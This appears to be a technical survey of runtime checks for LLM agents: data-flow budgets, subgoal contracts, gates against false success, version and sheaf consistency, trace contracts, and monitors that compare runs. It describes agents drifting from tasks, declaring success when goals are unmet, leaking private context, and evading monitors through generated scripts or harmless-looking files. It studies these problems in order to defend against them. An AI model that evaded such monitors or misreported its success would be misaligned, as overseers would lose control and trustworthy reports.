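Schneider and colleagues demonstrate the second phase on only three walkthroughs. The first phase's rules should have stopped the salary session from starting, because it combines a Confidential database tool with an upload tool. They should also have stopped a harmless walkthrough in which an agent queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It is therefore unclear how often the second phase would catch anything that the first had not already blocked.

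### Checking the goals an agent sets itself

An agent can also change its plan partway through a task. In Zhu and Wang's example of the failed software release, the agent dropped the review. Their system checks each new subgoal before the agent can pursue it.

The user first approves a contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, and any duties it must discharge, such as the review. When the agent proposes a subgoal, it must also submit all the action sequences that the subgoal could lead to. The checker requires

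K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L,

where K_new is the set of sequences the new subgoal allows, K_parent is what its parent goal still allows, t is the sequence of actions so far, and L is the set of sequences in the contract. The expression t⁻¹L means the continuations that L permits after t.

In the example, t is "select the unreviewed version". The contract then permits "record a review, direct traffic", but not "direct traffic" on its own. A subgoal that skips the review fails the test, so the checker rejects it before the agent directs any traffic. The system also checks each action just before it happens, in case the policy or the relevant data has changed since it accepted the subgoal.

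Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 pairs of cases. Each pair has a harmless plan and one that drifts away from the task.

| Method | Harmless plans completed | Drifted plans that reached a forbidden state | Drifted plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | 48 | 33 | 44 |
| Check on the full history and proposed continuation | 48 | 0 | 11 |
| Subgoal authorisation | 48 | 0 | 0 |

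The fixed list is a weak baseline. Subgoal authorisation prevented no more forbidden states than the history check did. Its advantage was in the other 11 drifted plans. Five claimed extra resources, five relied on outdated permissions, and one combined parallel subgoals without the required evidence. These seem worth stopping, although a history check extended to cover resources and outdated permissions might also stop most of them.

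The researchers wrote all the plans themselves, so the test doesn't show how often a language model drifts in this way, or whether it could submit its subgoals in the required form. Exact checking also takes a lot of computation when subgoals run in parallel. Two subgoals with four steps each can interleave in 70 ways, but three can interleave in 34,650. That exceeds the checker's limit of 4,096 sequences, so it returns "indeterminate" and blocks the plan unless the plan fixes more of the order.

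The designs record different things and have quite different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Design | What it carries forward | What it decides | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | Permitted sinks for each value | Whether data may reach a sink | Attack success of 0–4.8% | 25–68% without it |
| Path policies | Steps so far and facts about other agents | How likely the next action is to violate a policy | No experiment | None |
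| ToolGuardian | Facts about tools and earlier calls | Whether a call fits the task and the earlier calls | 20 of 20 scenarios correct | 16 of 20 without combination rules |
| Compositor | Strictest tool policy and highest sensitivity so far | Which tools may share a session, and whether data may leave | 42.5% or 79.2% of policy pairs blocked | None |
| Subgoal authorisation | Action sequences the task still permits | Whether a new subgoal or action may proceed | Forbidden state in 0 of 48 drifted plans | 33 of 48 with a fixed list, 0 with a history check |

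ChainCaps is the closest fit for the invoice leak, because the problem is where one file's contents came from. Subgoal authorisation suits tasks where the order of steps matters and someone can write down the permitted orders in advance.

### Actions outside the monitor's view

A monitor can track only what it observes. Some attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps had the agent write a script to run later or pass data between shell commands. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same problem for path policies, because a monitor may record a whole generated script as one step and miss a violation inside it.

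*Tether* illustrates how a rule's precision depends on the agent's tools. The rule about the server list can refer to exact events when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has only a general shell tool, the monitor receives each command as a string of text, so the rule can only approximate what its author meant.

*ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system, below the level of tool calls. Its test set has 190 recorded runs covering 38 rules. In some, the agent writes a program and then runs it, so the forbidden operation happens in a separate process. In others, the operation is in an auxiliary file that looks harmless.

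Operating-system checks can cover more of the routes by which a model's decision becomes an action, but they may have less information about what the agent is trying to do. *guardscope* (2026) examines this trade-off across 15 such routes. It also runs a fixed set of actions and compares the monitor's records with what the kernel observed, because a monitor's own log can't show the actions it missed.

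Missing history also limits what researchers can test. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks from existing benchmarks and concludes that rules about history first need trustworthy records of where data came from. The benchmarks must capture those records too.

### Wrong descriptions of tools and data

If an operator mistakenly gives the salary sheet the budget {screen, web}, ChainCaps will let the agent post the salaries. The non-amplification theorem still holds, because the data has reached only a sink that its source allowed. A malicious tool could also misstate its own limit or hide an effect.

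Schneider and colleagues propose that developers describe their own tools, since they know them best. Because developers also have an incentive to write permissive policies that let their tools run smoothly, a central security team would set minimum requirements.

ToolGuardian checks tools by running them. Ravindran and Deochake used 16 tools, half of which hid malicious code behind an unchanged description. They gave the logic rules progressively more evidence.

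| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected, out of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus behaviour in test runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone didn't separate the malicious tools from the harmless ones at all. Test runs helped considerably, although the rules then allowed all eight harmless tools only with restrictions. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also made legitimate administrative tools look dangerous.

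Zhu and Wang's contract has a similar weakness. Their proofs start from a structured contract that the user or a trusted service has approved, and don't cover translating an ordinary request into that contract. If the translation omits the review, the checker will accept a plan without one.

### Over-blocking in long sessions

Budgets only shrink, and a session's sensitivity level only rises, so restrictions build up as an agent works. Suppose 2% of documents carry a ban on email, and an agent reads 50 documents at random. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them carries the ban, and once the agent reads it, the agent can't send any email for the rest of the session, even about something unrelated.

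Schneider and colleagues argue for erring on this side because people can notice and correct a wrongful block but can't undo a leak. This is persuasive for a single decision. But people who are blocked repeatedly may start approving every release, or move a tool to a lower sensitivity level so that it works, and the policy would then permit the leaks it was meant to prevent.

They also suggest splitting a long workflow into shorter chains of tools, each with its own check. That would help with the 50 documents, since one restricted document would affect only its own chain. But the limits must stay attached to any data that passes between chains. If one session saves a salary summary to a shared folder and the next session treats that folder as unrestricted, the agent can email the summary. Several sessions can also each stay within their own limit while together sending out more than the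 user agreed to.

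## Testing whether passed gates add up to the goal

An unattended agent usually passes a series of gates and then reports that the task is done. Even if every gate is sound, meaning it passes only when its condition holds, the goal can still go unmet for two reasons. The gates may leave out something the goal requires, or they may have been run on different objects or versions, so that no single result meets all their conditions.

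In the invoice workflow, three gates might check that the agent opened every invoice, that the supplier totals match the ledger, and that the email goes to the auditor. All three can pass even if report.csv also contains the raw rows, because no gate checks for them. The developer could add a gate that does, but if the agent rewrites the file after that gate passes, the auditor receives a version the gate never checked.

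### The no-false-success theorem

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes Autopilot, a system designed to rule out false success, meaning that a run ends as "done" when the goal hasn't been met. A language model first turns the goal into a plan made up of stages. Each stage ends in a gate, which is a command that a computer can run, such as a test that a file exists. Ordinary software then starts a fresh agent session for each piece of work, runs the gate, and advances only if the gate passes. If the agent can't get past a gate, the run stalls, with the reason recorded.

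Let c₁, …, cₙ be the conditions that the gates stand for. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Gate soundness: whenever gate i passes, cᵢ holds.
2. Floor enforcement: a run can end as "done" only if every gate on its path actually ran and passed.
3. Plan coverage: if c₁, …, cₙ all hold, the goal holds.

Suppose a run ends as "done". Every gate on its path ran and passed, by floor enforcement, so c₁, …, cₙ all hold by soundness. The goal then holds by coverage.

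The agent's confidence doesn't affect this. A gate that wrongly rejects good work stalls the run but can't cause false success. A programmer can confirm that the floor is enforced by reading the code that sets the final status. Coverage is harder to confirm because a language model writes the plan and may leave something out.

### How plans lose conditions

In an early test on seven small coding tasks, a weak commercial model wrote the plans and did the work. In three of the seven runs, the agent passed every gate without achieving the goal, and Deng traced all three false successes to the plan. One goal was a file called hello.py with a passing test, but the plan's gates checked for hellopy.py and never ran a test. Another was a program that evaluates arithmetic and rejects malicious input, but the plan required only a function that adds two numbers.

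Deng then added a short script that audits the plan before work begins. It checks that file names in the goal also appear in the plan, and that the plan mentions tests and rejected inputs if the goal does. False successes fell from three to none, but correct successes also fell from two to none. The script blocked six of the seven tasks, and the other ran out of time.

The script is itself an unsound check on coverage. It searches the plan's descriptions as well as its gates, so a file that appears only in a description counts as covered. If the goal asks the program to reject attacks, the word "assert" anywhere in the plan satisfies the script's check for that requirement. In the default setup, a language model also compares the goal with any plan that passes the script.

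The main experiment used 20 small coding tasks and 50 real bug fixes, with three models and five runs of each combination. The two comparison systems were Reflexion, which has the agent reflect on its mistakes, and StateFlow, which follows a staged plan but can reach "done" without passing a gate.

| Outcome, out of 1,050 runs | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct success | 80 | 92 | 293 |
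| False success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct work not declared done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stall | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of declared successes that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Deng's table lists 85 correct successes for Autopilot, but that makes the Autopilot row add up to 1,055 runs. The success rates reported for each task type imply 80 correct successes.

Autopilot's false success rate of 0.95% is low partly because it includes 866 runs that the audit blocked before the agent did anything. Of the 184 runs that started, 10 ended in false success, or about 5%. On the bug fixes, Autopilot reported success in five of 750 runs and was wrong all five times. In three more runs, the saved status was "done" although the grader rejected the work, and Deng counts these as stalls.

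Deng attributes the ten false successes to plan coverage but doesn't report how often gates passed when they should have failed, so the figures don't show how much each problem contributed. The comparison with StateFlow doesn't isolate the effect of enforcing the gates, although Deng suggests it does, because only Autopilot had the audit. Much of the difference may come from Autopilot refusing to start tasks.

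### An error budget for gates and plans

The assumptions will rarely hold perfectly, but the theorem still gives a bound when they fail occasionally. Let εᵢ be the probability that, at some point in a run, gate i passes although cᵢ is false. Let δ be the probability that the plan omits a condition. If the software enforces the floor, false success requires at least one of these errors, so

P(false success) ≤ ε₁ + … + εₙ + δ.

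If each of ten gates has a 1% chance of error and the plan has a 5% chance of omitting something the goal requires, the chance of a wrong result is at most 10 × 1% + 5% = 15%. Making every gate ten times more reliable lowers this bound only to 6%, because the 5% chance of an omission remains.

| Error per gate | Chance that the plan omits a condition | Upper bound with ten gates | Chance of at least one error, if independent |
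|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 14.1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 6% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

These are upper bounds, partly because the sum counts a run twice if it contains two errors and partly because an error may do no harm. For example, the plan might omit a test for malicious input while the agent writes code that rejects it anyway, or one gate might pass bad work that a later gate stops. The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, which is useful because a model that misreads the task may write several bad gates at once.

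Each gate's 1% has to cover all attempts in a run. If a gate passes bad work 1% of the time per attempt and the agent gets three attempts, the chance that the gate passes bad work during the run can be as high as 3%, and the bound for ten such gates becomes 35%. The bound also applies to all runs, including those that stall. If only 30% of runs end as "done", a 6% rate of false success across all runs means that one in five reports of success is false.

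### Searching for a missing condition

Errors in a gate are easier to measure than conditions that no gate checks. A tester can give a gate a hundred known bad results and count how many pass. To find a missing condition, someone has to think of a result that passes every gate and still fails the goal.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, automates a related search for the fields that a check needs to read. The method looks for two situations that have identical recorded fields, but where an action is valid in only one. It then adds a field that distinguishes them, and repeats until it finds no more such pairs.

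Heng tried this on 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed along the way, such as by adding a special approval for hazardous goods. Across 40,000 decisions, a check that kept its original fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. The search accepted none, and reading the fields it used took 28% as much effort as reading all of them. When a purchasing freeze began but no field recorded it, the search reported the case as unresolved. The search was guaranteed to accept no invalid actions because the simulation was small enough for it to examine every possible situation, which isn't guaranteed in an open-ended task.

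A gate can also look relevant but measure the wrong quantity. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was limited to 20 commands in total. The first guard counted entries in an internal ledger, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands. When the guard counted the commands themselves and blocked the 21st, all five runs stayed within the limit.

### Checks that pass on different versions

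*Capability Sheaves for Compositional Agent-Harness Repair* (Batruin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that patches a code repository. One part of the system locates the file to edit. Another finds the API revision, the version of the programming interface that the file uses. A third preserves the source commit, the saved state of the repository that the file comes from, and a verifier picks the test to run. If the repository contains pay.py and refund.py, each part can give a correct answer about one of these files without all four describing the same one.

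| Check | File it examined | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the file | pay.py | pay.py | passes |
| Find the API revision | refund.py | revision 3 | passes |
| Preserve the source commit | pay.py | commit b07 | passes |
| Pick the test | refund.py | refund test | passes |

A final gate that receives only four passes can't detect the problem, because it would receive the same four passes if every check had examined pay.py. Its input must also identify the file each check examined.

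Mathematicians call the missing property gluing. Pieces of information glue when they agree wherever they overlap and so fit together into one whole, like overlapping photographs that form a panorama of a street. A sheaf is a structure that records the pieces and what they share, and guarantees that matching pieces come from exactly one whole. The pieces in the table don't glue because they overlap on the file name and disagree about it.

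Batruin proves that a candidate setup is acceptable exactly when every local check passes and every listed pair of shared values agrees. The proof assumes that each local check is accurate and that the list includes every overlap that matters. If nobody lists the file name as a value shared by the revision and the test, gluing can miss the mismatch.

Deng's theorem assumes that a condition stays true once its gate has passed, so mismatched versions are a problem for it too. If the agent edits the file afterwards, the condition may no longer hold. Restating the condition as "the test passed on the noon version" keeps it true, but then the conditions no longer imply that the final version is correct. This is formally a coverage failure, although adding more gates may not fix it if they also run before the last edit.

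Heng tested agents in a simulated telecom service where something silently undid a change the agent had already made. Agents whose calls went through ordinary policy checks scored an average of 0.07 out of 1 on these tasks, because nearly all of them treated the work as finished. When a monitor kept watching the result and sent the agent a single notification, the score rose to 1.00 in all 15 runs. Heng caused the failures deliberately, so the test doesn't measure how often they occur in practice.

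### Three requirements that cannot all hold

Batruin's full model has five requirements and compares only six of the ten possible pairs. Six are enough because equality is transitive. If the revision and the commit concern the same file, and the commit and the test concern the same file, then so do the revision and the test.

Other requirements can be compatible in pairs and still clash as a set. Heng gives a case with three agents that each control one setting, A, B or C. One pair of agents requires A = B, another requires B = C, and the third requires A ≠ C. The first two requirements together imply A = C, which contradicts the third.

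- A = B and B = C both hold if all three settings are 1.
- A = B and A ≠ C both hold if A and B are 1 and C is 2.
- B = C and A ≠ C both hold if A is 1 and B and C are 2.

But A = B and B = C imply A = C, which contradicts the third requirement, so no settings satisfy all three. The agents can't build what they have agreed to, but checking the requirements two at a time doesn't reveal the conflict.

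This false pass happens while the agents are still comparing the values they could accept. Once each has chosen a value, at least one requirement visibly fails. The danger is therefore greater when agents negotiate plans or ranges than when they exchange finished work.

Heng uses an older theorem from database theory to determine when pairwise checks are enough. They are enough if the overlaps between agents form a tree, as when each agent hands work to the next, or when all of them deal only with a coordinator that holds the shared information. If the overlaps contain a loop, some sets of requirements will be compatible in every pair but impossible to satisfy all at once.

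Checking larger groups doesn't remove the problem in general. Suppose ten agents are arranged in a ring, nine neighbouring pairs must match, and the tenth pair must differ. Any nine of these requirements can hold together, but all ten can't. A check on groups of ten would miss the same conflict in a longer ring.

Loops can also reveal errors when agents convert data between formats. In Heng's example, a design agent records a beam as 1 metre long and converts that to 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches. A cost agent converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. The 1.6% error is easy to overlook in one conversion, but it becomes obvious when the final length is compared with the original.

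### What the sheaf experiments measured

In Batruin's controlled test, two parts of a system agree on a value, but software between them holds an outdated copy. A simple score that compares each part with the copy reports two mismatches. The sheaf calculation cancels out the copy and compares the two parts directly.

The test had 20 groups of tasks, two models and 25 candidate sets of additions to the agent's software. The sheaf score found a working set on its first try in every group, while the simple score needed two tries. When the copy was up to date, both succeeded on the first try. An ordinary constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of requirements, did as well as the sheaf score throughout.

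The real-repository test used 875 candidate patches for 160 bug reports from 20 repositories. Batruin's first sheaf score could not rank the patches because it always gave every patch for the same bug the same value. A corrected version varied between patches.

| Method for choosing a patch | Bugs fixed, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Existing strong selector | 127 |
| Corrected sheaf score | 118 |
| Matched score without the sheaf calculation | 116 |
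| Exact scoring of the same evidence | 119 |

The two-bug advantage over the matched score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). A further version of the sheaf method learned when to keep the existing selector's choice, and it tied that selector at 127.

Batruin set a condition before the test. The method had to show a gain of at least four bugs, spread over at least six repositories, before it would be tried on a second set of 21 repositories. It failed, so the second set remains unopened. The negative result is more credible than most because nobody kept adjusting the method until it passed.

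However, it doesn't show that comparing versions is useless. The score had to use a language model's assessment of each edit to predict which patch would fix a bug. All the patches for a bug started from the same version of the code, so mismatched versions were probably not the main reason they failed.

Heng has better evidence that loops cause trouble in real data. Seven published vocabularies describe academic conferences, and matching programs try to link terms that mean the same thing. A chain of links can end up equating two terms that one vocabulary keeps apart, such as "Author" and "Author of paper". Of 45 networks of links produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained a clash of this kind that checking two vocabularies at a time could not reveal. A clash is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which link is wrong.

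Heng then had agents choose the links in 40 cases that contained a hidden clash.

| Arrangement | Cases with a clash left | Accuracy of the links (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| A separate call for each pair of vocabularies | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate calls and pairwise checks | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate calls and a check on the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

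The pairwise check flagged nothing. The network check found all nine clashes, but every call involved in a clash then dropped its own link, so the repair removed 47 links when nine well-chosen removals would have been enough, and accuracy fell. Showing everything to one agent worked at least as well, though this won't be possible when the data is too large or too sensitive to share.

### Whether version checks would do as well

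For the repository example, ordinary version control would probably be enough. A commit identifies the contents of the whole repository at one moment. If every check records the file and commit it examined, the final gate can compare those with the patch it is about to accept. Anything outside the repository, such as a downloaded library, needs its own recorded version.

Heng's results support this. In one simulation, a source document was reissued under a new revision number with the same contents, and checks on the contents alone accepted outdated work in all eight cases. Neither a conventional dependency-tracking tool nor Heng's more general system accepted any. The two also tied on an aircraft-design problem in which engineering software already checked that the disciplines agreed.

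Version checks need a complete list of what the agent relied on. In the telecom test, a figure changed after the agent had read it. A guard that checked only the current policy conditions let the agent act on the old figure in all ten runs. Recording the version of everything the agent had read, and comparing those versions before each change the agent made, prevented all ten errors. Databases have long used this method. With a language model, the list has to include information from earlier in the conversation, such as a price the model read five turns ago, even if the final call never mentions it.

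A shared identifier can't reveal the faulty beam conversion, because all three agents may correctly label their record "beam 12, version 4" while disagreeing about the beam's length. Heng planted 600 errors of this kind in networks of conversions. Following the conversions around each independent loop caught all of them, while checking identifiers or single pairs caught none. The loop check takes one comparison per independent loop and doesn't require software built on sheaves, since a standard program for grouping connected items gave the same answers.

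The mathematics seems most useful for deciding which checks a workflow needs. It shows when pairwise checks are enough and why a loop may need its own check. For matching files, commits and tests, neither paper demonstrates an advantage over recording versions carefully. Heng expects the mathematics to do only as well as existing tools wherever they already track the relevant information.

### Contracts between steps

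A contract states what a step assumes when it starts and what it guarantees when it finishes. For the contracts to ensure that a workflow reaches its goal, the guarantees of earlier steps must imply the assumptions of each later step, and the guarantees that still hold at the end must imply the goal. Developers can check both conditions by comparing the contracts before running the workflow.

In the invoice workflow, suppose the export step guarantees that report.csv contains a correct total for every supplier, and the email step assumes that report.csv contains only totals. A file with correct totals and all the raw rows meets the guarantee but not the assumption, so both steps can follow their instructions and the auditor will still receive the raw rows. A reviewer can find this mismatch by writing the guarantee and the assumption side by side.

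*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an engineering example. An agent redesigns a battery cold plate, a metal plate with channels for coolant, replacing the eight-channel geometry G17 with the twelve-channel G18. A simulation then calculates temperature and pressure. If the simulation's input still refers to G17, it can finish normally and produce a well-formed report about the wrong design.

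They propose that a design agent hand over the following:

- a fixed reference to G18, which nobody can later point at a different file
- its version and configuration
- what actually changed
- which connections the next agent must preserve, such as the coolant inlet
- anything still unresolved

The simulation agent then checks that the request is for G18 and that its mesh was built from that geometry. A message that the design is finished can't replace these checks. If another agent produces G19 while the simulation is running, the results are still valid for G18, but nobody may register them as evidence about G19 without a new assessment.

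Wang and colleagues also keep "unknown" separate from "pass". A positive verdict requires that no violation is confirmed and that no fact needed for the decision is missing. Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a pass. In one of their simulations, the agent supplied all the required evidence, and it showed that the design failed.

Wang and colleagues' prototypes also had contract failures, including omitted mandatory checks and inconsistent mappings from one module's output to the next one's input. The paper reports that none of 29 test cases led to a hazardous change. These cases were a fixed set for testing conformance to the specification, and Wang and colleagues stress that the result does not estimate the probability of safe operation.

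### Finding a mismatch in a recorded run

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, apply contracts to a detailed record of a run. Each entry contains the agent, its action, the result, and links, such as "derived from", to the data involved. A step contract tests one entry, while a trace contract tests the run so far and can therefore compare steps.

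One of their templates requires a verification step shortly before any action with an outside effect. Suppose verification must happen within the five steps before the action, and the record of an invoice run ends as follows.

| Step | Action | Version of report.csv |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agent writes the supplier totals | 1 |
| 11 | Verifier finds no raw rows | 1 |
| 12 | Agent adds raw rows to explain a discrepancy | 2 |
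| 13 | Agent emails the file | 2 |

The run satisfies the template because a verification took place two steps before the email. A better trace contract would require that the verifier passed the same version the agent sends. Software that checks the trace against this contract after every entry finds the first violation at step 13. It can also block the email if it runs before the email goes out.

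The mistake may have happened before the first violation. Here, the edit at step 12 introduced the error, and sending the file would otherwise have been fine. The links in the record let a developer trace version 2 back to that edit, and then to the invoices that supplied the rows. Without those links or the version numbers, the record would contain only a successful verification followed by an email.

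The framework also saves the random seed, the tool results and the documents the agent retrieved, so that developers can replay the run after changing a prompt or a rule. Paduraru and colleagues count contract violations separately from task failures, because a run can satisfy every contract and still produce the wrong result. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how many mismatches the contracts would catch in practice or how much work the contracts would take to write.

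## Violations that appear only when runs are compared

A contract on the record of a single run can relate any step to any earlier one. It still misses some violations, because every step and every sequence of steps in the run is acceptable, and the fault appears only when the run is compared with another.

Pandey and colleagues' scheduling assistant is allowed to share whether each slot in the user's calendar is free, but not why a slot is busy.

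| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Neither run is faulty on its own, since in each the assistant offers a free slot and doesn't say why the busy one is taken. But only the hidden reason differs between the runs, so unless the assistant chooses at random, that reason must have changed the offer. A colleague who knew this habit could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the hidden reason is an interview.

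### The purpose condition

The purpose part of the user's policy requires that runs which agree on the ordinary inputs and on the authorised context also agree on what they disclose. If R is the set of runs the agent can produce, then for all runs t and t′ in R:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

- low(t) is the ordinary input, including the declared purpose.
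- hi(t) is the private context the agent may read, and D keeps the part that the purpose authorises it to use. For the assistant, D keeps which slots are free or busy and drops the reasons.
- obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the details the policy cares about, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient.

Runs A and B agree on low and D but offer different slots, so together they break the condition.

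Someone has to choose D and α, and the verdict depends on that choice. If the user lets the assistant take confidential appointments into account, D includes that fact and the same two runs are not a violation. They are also not a violation if α ignores which slot the assistant offers.

Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs is in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose average response time over all runs must stay below a second, so whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

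Noninterference, a security policy from 1982, is the best-known hyperproperty. It requires that secret inputs not affect what people without clearance can observe. The purpose condition is looser because it lets disclosures depend on the authorised part of the private context. It is a "2-safety" property because two runs are always enough to prove a violation, and adding more runs can't undo the violation.

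### Why a single-run monitor misses every violation

The central theorem of Pandey and colleagues is that if a monitor reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm (an alarm about an agent that satisfies the purpose condition), it detects no violations of that condition.

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that can produce only t. The only comparison available is between t and itself. The inputs match and so do the disclosures, so this agent satisfies the condition.
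2. An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm for this agent. A monitor that never raises one must stay silent on t.
3. Since t could be any run, the monitor stays silent on every run, including A and B.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its decision, so neither a more capable model judge nor a fuller record of the same run would help.

The argument depends heavily on the word "never", though. The agent with only one possible run is imaginary, and a developer usually knows something about how the real agent behaves. If the assistant has offered the earliest free slot for months, an offer of slot 11 is a reason to look closer, even though it might be a false alarm.

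Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much a single-run monitor can gain by tolerating false alarms. Let P₀ be the distribution of runs when the agent doesn't leak, and P₁ the distribution when it does. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of runs. The runs that trigger an alarm form one such set, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

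If TV is 0.3, a monitor that catches half of the leaking runs must also flag at least 20% of clean ones. If TV is 0, no monitor can flag leaking runs more often than clean ones.

Tracking data through the run doesn't avoid the problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) shows that the labels Fides attaches to data can enforce explicit secrecy, which concerns protected data that itself flows into an output. The slot number in runs A and B comes from the free/busy list, which the assistant may share. The reason affects only which number the assistant picks. A monitor could treat everything the agent writes after reading the reasons as restricted, much as ChainCaps does with its budget for the whole context, but it would then also block harmless offers.

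### Agents that behave randomly

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce slot 10 today and slot 11 tomorrow. An agent that picks between the two at random violates the purpose condition as written, even though its choice reveals nothing about the interview. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues instead require that, given the same ordinary inputs and authorised context, the probability of each disclosure must stay the same whatever the hidden reason is.

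One run can't show whether an agent meets this requirement, because an offer of slot 11 could come from the coin-tosser or from an agent that favours slot 11 on interview days. A single pair of runs isn't enough either, because the coin-tosser's offers differ half the time. The monitor has to compare how often the agent offers each slot across many runs.

Suppose an assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 60% when it is an interview. After 100 runs of each kind, the expected gap of 10 percentage points is only 1.4 times its standard error, so a gap that size could easily arise by chance. After 400 of each, the ratio is 2.9. Detecting a one-point gap as clearly would take about 40,000 runs of each kind.

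The number of runs needed to detect a leak generally grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the gap. Xu proves this even for agents with only two possible responses. Comparing runs can provide only statistical evidence, because for any number of runs, some leaking agent has a gap too small to detect with that many runs.

Small gaps also reveal less about the user's hidden reason. If a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that the user has an interview, an offer of slot 11 from this assistant should raise that to about 12%. If the assistant offered slot 11 only on interview days, the same offer would make the colleague certain. Small gaps become more serious when someone can observe many offers influenced by the same hidden reason, such as a weekly medical appointment.

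### What existing monitors observe

Pandey and colleagues arrange monitors in levels, each of which can observe everything the level below it can and something more. They split the five parts of the user's policy into eight kinds of failure, then count how many each level misses.

| Level | What the monitor can also observe | Kinds of failure missed, out of 8 | Surveyed designs |
|---|---|---|---|
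| P0 | Nothing beyond the current action | 8 | Per-tool approval |
| P1 | An estimate of the user's intent | 7 | Task Shield |
| P2 | Labels for purpose and data flow | 6 | |
| P3 | Where data came from | 5 | RTBAS |
| P4 | The user's consent for each action | 4 | |
| P5 | Delegated authority and whether it still holds | 3 | CaMeL |
| P5+ | Running summaries of intent and consent | 2 | |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | 1 | Fides, SAFEFLOW |
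| P7 | Other runs with the same purpose | 0 | None |

The guard that stopped the calendar agent from exceeding its total consent worked at level P5+. Guards at levels up to P6 miss the dependence on a hidden reason. Fides and SAFEFLOW cover one of the seven kinds of violation, but only by also blocking some permitted disclosures.

As with accumulated consent, the ratings are based on generous readings of published designs, not tests of the software, so a real installation might do worse. It could do better on the hidden reason only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms. The counts in the middle of the ladder depend on how the researchers divided up the failures.

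One working example, built in LangGraph, used a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose, provenance and consent. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs, but a comparison of the runs flagged their different offers.

At least one design outside the survey, *MELON* (2025), already compares runs, but it does so to detect attacks. It replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt and runs the agent again. If a tool call in the original run resembles one in the rerun, the call probably came from planted instructions, so MELON treats it as an attack. A test of the purpose condition would instead keep the task and change the private reason.

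### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs step by step. They repeated each of ten scenarios, which had different slots, reasons and wording, three times. They also tried harmless runs that offered the same slot, and an obvious violation in which the agent forwards data to an outsider. Finally, they showed each model both violating runs together.

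| What the model judged | Times it objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Violating runs, one step at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one step at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Data forwarded to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both violating runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

Kimi blocked 3 of 180 individual steps, which isn't much evidence that it noticed anything, because the models objected to harmless steps about as often. Approving the steps was also reasonable, since nothing in either run showed that the run was part of a violation.

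The paired score of 30 out of 30 is less conclusive than it appears. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for the paired view. A model that flagged any two different offers would also score 30, but it would raise a false alarm on the coin-tossing assistant about half the time. The three repetitions of each scenario mainly measure consistency, so the test has closer to ten independent cases than thirty.

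Xu measured both kinds of error in a related test. A customer asks a service for a personal detail, and the response gives either the customer's own value or another customer's. The test covers 40 kinds of detail, with values chosen so that neither looks more suspicious than the other. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean responses approved. Guessing scores 50%.

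| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (it imagined the second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

For the second run, the researcher repeated the request after changing the other customer's data. The monitors needed both the extra information and an explicit rule for using it. Imagining a second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The model usually repeated the value it was shown.

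The method also worked unevenly on a second problem, detecting whether a model changes its verdict on a claim to agree with the user. Monitors given two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on the customer data and 50% on this problem, so developers would need to test each monitor on the property they want it to check.

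### Whether agents leak in practice

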